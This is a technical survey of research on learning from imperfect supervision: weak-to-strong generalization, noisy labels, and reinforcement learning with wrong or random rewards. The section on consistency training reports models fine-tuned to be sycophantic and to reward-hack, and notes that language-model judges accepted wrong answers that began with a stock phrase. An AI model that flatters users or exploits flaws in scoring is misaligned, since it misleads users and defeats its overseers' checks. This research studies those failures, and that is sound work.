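Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves by at least the amount it disagrees with its teacher:

student error ≤ teacher error − student–teacher disagreement.

Each term is an average squared difference. The student's possible functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer. It must also contain the true function, and the student must be the function in the set closest to the teacher.

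The proof is geometric. The student is the point in a convex set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in that set. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

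As an example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct output is x₁, but the teacher has learned 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂, so its mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A student that can use only x₁ matches the teacher most closely by learning 0.8x₁. The mean squared difference between student and teacher is then 0.25, and the student's error is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04. The student avoids the teacher's error from x₂ because it cannot use x₂, but it copies the error in the coefficient of x₁.

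A student that can also use x₂ reproduces the teacher exactly, so the disagreement and the gain are both zero. In this theory, a student that can predict all the teacher's errors learns all of them. A "strong" model is one whose features suit the task, which need not be the more flexible model. Charikar and colleagues found that with little data, the less expressive of two models could have the better features and make the better student.

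A student's disagreement with its teacher is not evidence that it has improved on the teacher if the student cannot represent the true function. For example, if the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the teacher has learned x₁ + 0.9x₂, a student limited to x₁ disagrees with the teacher by 0.81, but its error is 1, compared with 0.01 for the teacher. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers students that can only approximate the true function and are trained on limited data, but it adds error terms.

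Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to cross-entropy and so to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, and their inequality has a remainder:

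student error ≤ teacher error − disagreement + ε.

The remainder ε is zero when the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Suppose the term 0.5x₂ in the example is an accident of the teacher's training data and is equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. The average teacher is then 0.8x₁, and a student that learns this function removes the error. If every teacher has the same error of +0.5x₂, the average teacher has it too, and a student that matches the average is no more accurate than its teacher.

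The condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement, and the average teacher is usually impossible to compute. In an example with ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), Xu and colleagues proved that making the student larger brings ε to zero while the disagreement stays positive. The student's size therefore matters in this example, although it plays no part in the geometric argument.

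### Three ways to beat a teacher

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) examined how a student could outperform its teacher. One way is through stronger regularisation, which they studied using a teacher that fits noisy data by ridge regression and a student that fits the teacher's outputs the same way.

Suppose, for example, that a single true weight has variance 1 around zero, and the teacher's estimate of it adds an independent error of variance 1. If the student multiplies this estimate by c, the student's expected squared error is (1 − c)² + c². Copying the teacher (c = 1) gives an error of 1, and halving the estimate gives 0.5. But if the teacher had already halved its estimate, halving it again would raise the error to 0.625. In the full model, the best penalty for the teacher is σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features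 and n the number of training examples. Moniri and Hassani proved that a student using ordinary ridge regression can't beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above this value.

A student can beat even the best-regularised teacher if its penalty suits the task better, for instance by penalising irrelevant features more than relevant ones. Pretraining might give the student this preference for relevant features. The student's advantage depends on the penalty. Without one, a linear student trained on more examples than features would recover the teacher's weights exactly, including their errors.

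Their third mechanism requires networks that learn features. The target has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. A pretrained student already has the hard part and learns the easy part from the teacher, so it ends up with both. Of their mechanisms, this one most closely resembles the situation of a large language model. It suggests that being able to predict the teacher's errors doesn't necessarily ruin such a student, as long as training doesn't overwrite what it learned in pretraining, but their theorems don't prove this.

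*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error. It concludes that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train so long that it overfits the teacher's labels.

### Training on solutions with wrong answers

A worked solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. *Shape of Thought* tested whether models could learn from such solutions. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and an automatic check separated those with right final answers from those with wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or correct solutions written by people.

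The table gives the highest test accuracy reached during training, in per cent. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. A wrong solution in MBPP is a program that fails a test. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task and student | Human solutions | Human solutions, paraphrased | Wrong answers | Right answers |
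|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | – | – | 16 | 36 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on human-written solutions in every comparison. The gain on MATH is small, about ten problems out of 500. On GSM8K, the solutions with wrong answers also did slightly better than those with correct answers, but the correct ones were a random sample from a larger set, so the two sets may differ in difficulty.

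*Shape of Thought* explains its results by proposing that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, the small Gemma model had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on generated ones, whether right or wrong. Student models also learned more from the human solutions after the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrased them without adding detail. But the paraphrase lowered perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, only from 3.996 to 3.873, so rewriting may have helped in other ways as well.

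Correctness matters as well as closeness. Training on generated solutions with right answers gave better results than training on those with wrong answers on every dataset except GSM8K. On Countdown, where one wrong operation misses the target, the results were about twice as good. The researchers also generated thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right-answer solutions to MATH problems. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 23 per cent with no flawed solutions to 18 per cent when a quarter were flawed, 14 when half were and 8 when all were. It had scored 12 per cent before any fine-tuning. The flawed solutions were as familiar to the model as the right ones, with a starting loss of 0.59, but accuracy still fell as their share grew.

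The final answer is also a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. In one problem, the task is to count the ways to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A generated solution counted overlapping cases and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which was correct by luck. In a hand check, four of ten Gemma solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems.

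Havrilla and Iyer's distinction between isolated miscalculations and errors that corrupt every later step, mentioned in the first section, fits this pattern. Fine-tuning scores each word or symbol given the text before it, so if a solution contains 12 × 4 = 46 followed by 46 + 7 = 53, only the first result is wrong in context. The second step is still a valid example of addition. But an invented formula can turn most of the remaining steps into examples of bad reasoning.

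### Errors in the question and errors in the answer

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found the same difference between incidental and essential errors. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks, with 20, 30 or 40 per cent noise. It compared wrong target answers with spelling mistakes and grammatical errors in the input. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for sentiment classification.

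| Model | Clean data | 40% flipped labels | 40% spelling noise | 40% grammatical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

Spelling and grammar noise had almost no effect because it leaves the sentiment of a review intact. Flipped labels did much more harm. In translation, however, Llama-2's BLEU score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4 when 40 per cent of the reference translations were unrelated sentences. Unrelated sentences have no common pattern, so the model can learn little from them in place of translation.

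Some differences in the study's results are probably due to chance. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with clean labels, and it did far worse on question answering at 30 per cent noise than at 40. The study also used only random label errors. It cites a 2022 paper by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse under realistic errors that depended on the input.

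### Choosing labels that agree with each other

Instead of using an unreliable teacher, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took the labels from the pretrained model itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The first term is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from its input xᵢ and the other examples, which are included in the prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled "true", and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Without I(D), labelling every example "true" could score well, and on one dataset the search almost always ended with those labels.

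The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps the change only if the score rises, but early in the search it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to escape a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

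Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the resulting labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels, with 77.0 against 78.1 per cent at judging mathematical solutions and 90.9 against 92.0 per cent on TruthfulQA. The method scored 68.0 per cent at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5 per cent for labels from single human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built from such labels. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the comparison.

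The method finds only concepts the model already has. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance. The model would predict labels based on some ordinary notion of poetic quality more easily than labels based on mentions of the sun.

In another test, Wen and colleagues corrupted correct labels at random until they were as accurate as the model's own labels. The model's labels worked better, even though GPT-4o's patterned errors had harmed a student more than random ones did in the earlier finding. The results may differ because the labels in this test were examples in a prompt, given to the same model that had produced them. Its mistakes would have fitted the concept it was using, whereas random ones made that concept harder to recognise.

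*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects such methods with description length. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to its own answers, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under that model. If the model predicts each of 100 true-or-false labels from the earlier ones with probability 0.95, stating them all takes 100 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 7.4 bits, compared with 100 bits for coin flips. A stray error takes 4.3 bits instead of 0.07, so removing it shortens the description. A popular misconception takes no more bits than the truth if the model predicts it with the same confidence. Coherence therefore helps expose mistakes that conflict with the model's other answers, but not mistakes that fit them.

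### When agreement keeps an error in place

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven training methods that reward agreement between a model's outputs or internal activations. Some methods pick the model's most confident answer or have it revise a draft. Others train it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue.

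One misbehaviour was sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the training examples, users proposed correct greatest common divisors and the model confirmed them. Two rules fit these examples, "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer", and the models used in the experiment had learned to confirm wrong answers too.

The results varied with the type of misbehaviour. Five methods that generate new training answers reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 per cent, but sycophancy in only 25 per cent. A method that makes internal activations agree lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19 points. The five answer-generating methods had no systematic effect on models that had learned a spurious cue in restaurant reviews.

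Africa and Mani think stability explains the difference. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and confirmation, while reward hacking took many forms. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

Selecting among answers can amplify a stable behaviour. If 60 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic and sycophantic answers always score higher, choosing the best of three gives a sycophantic answer with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the probability stays at 60 per cent. Africa and Mani proved a general version of this, but in most of their experiments the scores were almost unrelated to misbehaviour. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking, by 7 points, so much of that improvement probably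 came from training on self-generated text rather than from agreement. The same control left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas picking the most confident answer raised it by 4 points and revising drafts raised it by 8. Selection or revision therefore seems to affect sycophancy, but the evidence on how is incomplete.

The effect also depended on the model's starting behaviour. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base Llama models but hardly changed it in versions already trained to follow instructions. Irpan and colleagues had earlier used the same activation method to reduce sycophancy in ordinary assistants. Their models usually answered correctly when the prompt contained no misleading opinion, so training for consistency carried the correct answer over to prompts that did. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on the clean prompts, so the same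 training carried the sycophancy over instead.

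## Reinforcement learning with wrong or random rewards

Some language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have improved at mathematics even when the automatic check used wrong answers or the rewards were random. Researchers disagree about whether these models learned the correct rule from faulty rewards or only began to use abilities they already had.

### From sampled answers to updates

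Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The checker compares each one with a reference answer and gives it a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one.

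If two of eight answers match the reference, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two matching answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If none match, all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. In reinforcement learning, an active wrong label pushes the model toward the wrong answer, while an inactive one only wastes training effort. In supervised training, by contrast, every wrong label adds to the loss.

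In practice the boundary is gradual. A wrong answer that the model gives 5 per cent of the time appears in about 34 per cent of groups of eight, and one given 0.1 per cent of the time appears in less than 1 per cent. But a rare match has a strong effect. If one answer in eight matches, its advantage is +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 even if some of them are correct.

### When the checker makes random mistakes

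Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

expected observed reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward.

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still earn more, as they do whenever ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1. The same condition applies to two-class label noise. With ρ₀ = 0.7 and ρ₁ = 0.4, wrong answers would earn 0.7 on average and correct ones 0.6, so training would favour the wrong answers.

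Real error rates can be high. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Such a checker may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. Cai and colleagues also cite language-model judges that accepted 35 to 66.8 per cent of wrong answers when these began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

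They propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

(R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

At the rates above, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.286 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.143. On average, a correct answer then gets 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, which are the true rewards.

The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ = 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1 = −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

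In this simple model, however, the uncorrected rewards already push training in the right direction on average. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update, and multiplying every reward by 0.7 only makes the update smaller. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction, because it removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages. Some of the improvement over ordinary GRPO may therefore come from leaving out the normalisation.

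With artificial errors at these rates, both corrections brought average accuracy close to that of training on clean rewards. For real errors, Cai and colleagues estimated ρ₁ by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
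|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 29.6% |
| Rule-based checker with rechecking | 39.3% |
| Rule-based checker with rechecking and forward correction | 43.1% |

In another test, the checker's errors depended on how the model formatted its answer. The checker accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers, and it rejected 5 per cent of correct ones in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Correct answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format, because the two error rates added up to less than 1. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent when it was trained on these rewards. With the forward correction, it reached 31.9 per cent.

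### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

A reward decided by a fair coin has ρ₀ = ρ₁ = 0.5. These sum to 1, so the reward contains no information about correctness. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that such rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from a baseline of 49.4 per cent.

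| Reward | Answers that receive it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the requested answer box | 13.8 |

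The random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models, which come from other developers. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than correct labels changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Behaviour left over from pretraining

Shao and colleagues explain part of the gain by a behaviour they call code reasoning. In 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then its output, although it could not run code. Of these answers, 60.9 per cent were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

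If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4 to about 59.5 per cent, roughly half the gain from random rewards. The rest of the gain must have come from higher accuracy within the individual kinds of answer.

Two interventions support a causal role for code. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, and the format reward stopped helping when the researchers withheld it from answers containing Python. The incorrect-label reward still worked under the same restriction on MATH-500, though its gains on harder benchmarks shrank. Shao and colleagues suggest that this reward also encouraged other useful behaviour, such as less repetition.

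Making a model's most common behaviour more common helps only if that behaviour tends to produce correct answers. The Python instruction reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. A version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but only 21 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 40 per cent of its answers without code.

### How random rewards can have a direction

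GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards penalise answers with code as often as they reinforce them, and the average advantage of any answer is zero. The fact that most answers contain code therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards favour it.

Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these updates can move a token's probability. It stops them from raising the probability further once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and from lowering it further once it falls below 0.8 times that value. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block further decreases below 0.68. Random updates therefore raise the token's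 probability on average. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.12 and 0.08, so clipping doesn't favor increases in the same way.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though individual runs varied widely and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this isn't enough to improve accuracy. Clipping can explain why common behaviour becomes more common, but not why that behaviour gives correct answers.

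### Benchmarks in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given only the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released later, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

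Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly reduced accuracy.

This is strong evidence that MATH-500 scores exaggerate what random rewards can do. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect. The new problems are also of a different type from those in MATH-500, and code reasoning may be less useful on them. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which word-for-word recall can't explain. Chen and colleagues also propose a model of how spurious rewards could help without contamination.

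*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen models and attributes the shift toward memorised answers to particular layers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This criterion could also include questions the model had learned to solve.

### Correct answers among the wrong labels

The result for incorrect labels has a further problem, because some of the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "incorrect" labels from Shao and colleagues by hand and found eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key. In other cases, the automatic checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

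Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare them with the labels. They then inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors. The process removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems. Shao and colleagues had already noted that many of their incorrect labels were close to the true values, but had not measured how many were actually correct.

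Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. The wrong labels also did no better than format rewards, which only require the model to put its answer in the box. The loss was smaller at lower noise rates, down to 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

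The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues already found that training on incorrect labels gave a MATH-500 score 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones. With the accidentally correct labels removed, the gap was 9.0 points, although the training settings also differed slightly. Both studies show that wrong labels lead to lower accuracy than correct ones, and neither shows that the model learned any mathematics from the wrong labels.

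Zhu and Kang's finding also doesn't undermine the coin-flip result, because coin flips use no labels that could be accidentally right. They tested random reference answers, whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. But these rewards differ from coin flips, since an answer earns one only by matching a particular number. Most of the reference answers would be inactive. The few matches would mostly reinforce wrong answers that matched by chance, each with a large advantage, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

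Training the model on its own wrong answers was also easier than training it on correct ones. Average rewards were 149 per cent higher because the model already tended to give the rewarded answers. Its outputs became more predictable and its solutions shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

### Why corrections for random errors fail here

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training algorithms with half of the labels wrong, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, using the true noise rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

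The channel model suggests that this happens because the checker's errors are spread unevenly across problems. When half of the reference answers are wrong, the checker rejects correct answers half the time on average, but ρ₁ is 0 on problems with a correct label and 1 on problems with a wrong one. On problems with a wrong label, ρ₀ is also above 0 whenever the model sometimes gives the wrong reference answer. The sum ρ₀ + ρ₁ then exceeds 1, so training on such a problem favours a wrong answer. A single correction that assumes ρ₁ = 0.5 fits neither kind of problem. As in the comparison of fixed and fresh label noise, sampling the same problem more often doesn't average out an error that repeats every time.

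Errors by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

### What mislabelled problems gain from correct ones

If errors on one problem don't average out, a model can still learn the right answer from other problems. Yang and colleagues studied this with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base and 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong labels. They took the model's most common answer to each problem as its prediction. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. It later levelled off at around 60 per cent, with accuracy on the mislabelled problems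 falling behind. Yang and colleagues call the first stage early correctness coherence, and it resembles early learning in image classifiers.

Their explanation is that the same weights produce the answers to all the problems. An update that makes the correct solution to one problem more probable often does the same for another, for example by improving the model's algebra. Wrong labels push in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues express the balance as

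drift = γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n,

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much an update on a correct problem helps a mislabelled one. If the drift is positive, the correct answer gains on the wrong label even where the label is wrong. This happens when ρ is below

ρ_c = γG_c/(γG_c + G_n).

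With γ = 0.5 and G_c = G_n = 1, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. At 20 per cent noise the drift is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, and at 50 per cent it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. If the model rarely produces the wrong labels, so that G_n is 0.25, the threshold rises to two thirds. Wrong labels that the model often produces (active labels) should therefore do more harm than those it rarely produces (inactive labels) at the same noise rate.

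The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, so it does not apply to the incorrect labels used by Shao and colleagues. Those labels were the model's most common answers, so they started out more probable than the correct ones.

### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

Yang and colleagues used the early stage to repair labels during training. After several passes through the data, their method replaces a problem's label with the model's majority answer if the share of samples giving that answer has been rising and the answer has been the most common one over training so far. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8 per cent.

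| Share of wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with replacement | Active: GRPO | Active: with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Replacement helped at every noise rate, though by different amounts. With active noise in half of the labels, over 90 per cent of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct, compared with less than 70 per cent of the rest. Dropping either condition reduced the accuracy of the selection by about 20 points. With 4,000 training problems, the method also raised accuracy from 37.8 to 41.4 per cent under active noise and from 40.5 to 46.1 per cent under inactive noise.

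Keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, a common method in image classification, reduced accuracy from 35.5 to 18.1 per cent when half of the labels were active and wrong. In RLVR, a small loss often means that all the sampled answers to a problem received the same reward, so the model can't learn from that problem.

### Majority votes as rewards

Some methods use no reference answers and instead reward the model for giving the most common answer among its samples. This works if the most common answer is usually right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The correct answer gets more votes than the wrong one only about 15 per cent of the time with 64 samples, and almost never with 640. Training then usually rewards the wrong answer and makes it more common.

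If the labels are updated during training, a model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Other training on self-generated labels has the same weakness, because agreement can preserve an error.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses majority votes in this way, reached 36.9 per cent on the six benchmarks, slightly better than GRPO with half of the labels wrong but well below GRPO with 10 per cent inactive noise. Three methods that rewarded the model's confidence instead of agreement reached only 17.3 to 20.6 per cent, below the untrained model. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. Yang and colleagues' method is less exposed to these risks because it keeps the original label until a majority answer has proved stable, and because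 the correct labels have already influenced the model by then. A wrong answer that is stable and increasingly common would still pass the method's checks.

### Recovering a rule or releasing an ability

A coin-flip reward contains no rule to learn, so the gains from it must come from what the model had already learned. Changes to the prompt can produce similar gains. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without training. Wu and colleagues found that the model also did much better without its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from RLVR only raised it to that level.

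Training on entirely wrong labels seems to work the same way. Zhu and Kang measured how many problems a model could solve at least once in several attempts. Training on wrong labels lowered this score by up to 6.1 points compared with the untrained model, whereas training on clean labels raised it. Wu and colleagues also found that only correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond its earlier ceiling on new arithmetic problems.

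Yang and colleagues found that correct labels on some problems helped the model find right answers to others whose labels were wrong. But much of the gain in accuracy needed few correct labels. With 90 per cent inactive noise, only 80 of the 800 problems had a usable label, and accuracy still rose from 24.8 to 36.2 per cent. TTRL did about as well with no labels. The further rise to 44.5 per cent with 720 correct labels is better evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

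RLVR can also recover only answers that the model can already produce, since an answer that is never sampled can't earn a reward. A network trained on noisy image labels doesn't have this limit.

The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* acknowledges that large gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability, and the ICML 2026 version recommends using random or otherwise spurious rewards as controls. On MATH-500, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If a method gained 25 points from noisy labels, only the 3.6 points above the random-reward control would be possible evidence that the model had learned from those labels.

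## How language models choose simple explanations of the examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights the way labels and rewards do, but they too usually fit many rules, and the model's answer favours one of them. A Bayesian calculation explains why the model may favour a simpler one, and shows how much the choice depends on the tasks the model was pretrained on.

### Averaging over hypotheses

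Suppose a model trains on sequences from many tasks, each with its own hidden rule. The lowest average loss belongs to a predictor that weights every rule h by its probability given the prompt:

p(next | prompt) = Σₕ p(h | prompt) × p(next | prompt, h).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule h given the prompt, p(h | prompt), is proportional to p(h) × p(prompt | h). The prior, p(h), is the rule's frequency in pretraining, and p(prompt | h) is the probability that the rule would produce this prompt. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) describes this Bayesian account as one of the dominant views of in-context learning.

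If a hypothesis has adjustable parameters, p(prompt | h) is an average over their possible values. Take ten tosses of a coin. Under one hypothesis the coin is fair, so any particular sequence has probability 1/2¹⁰. Under the other it has an unknown probability of heads θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance. A sequence of h heads and t tails then has probability

∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t!/(h + t + 1)!

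| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, best value of θ | Unknown bias, averaged over θ | Odds after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/149 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for the unknown bias |

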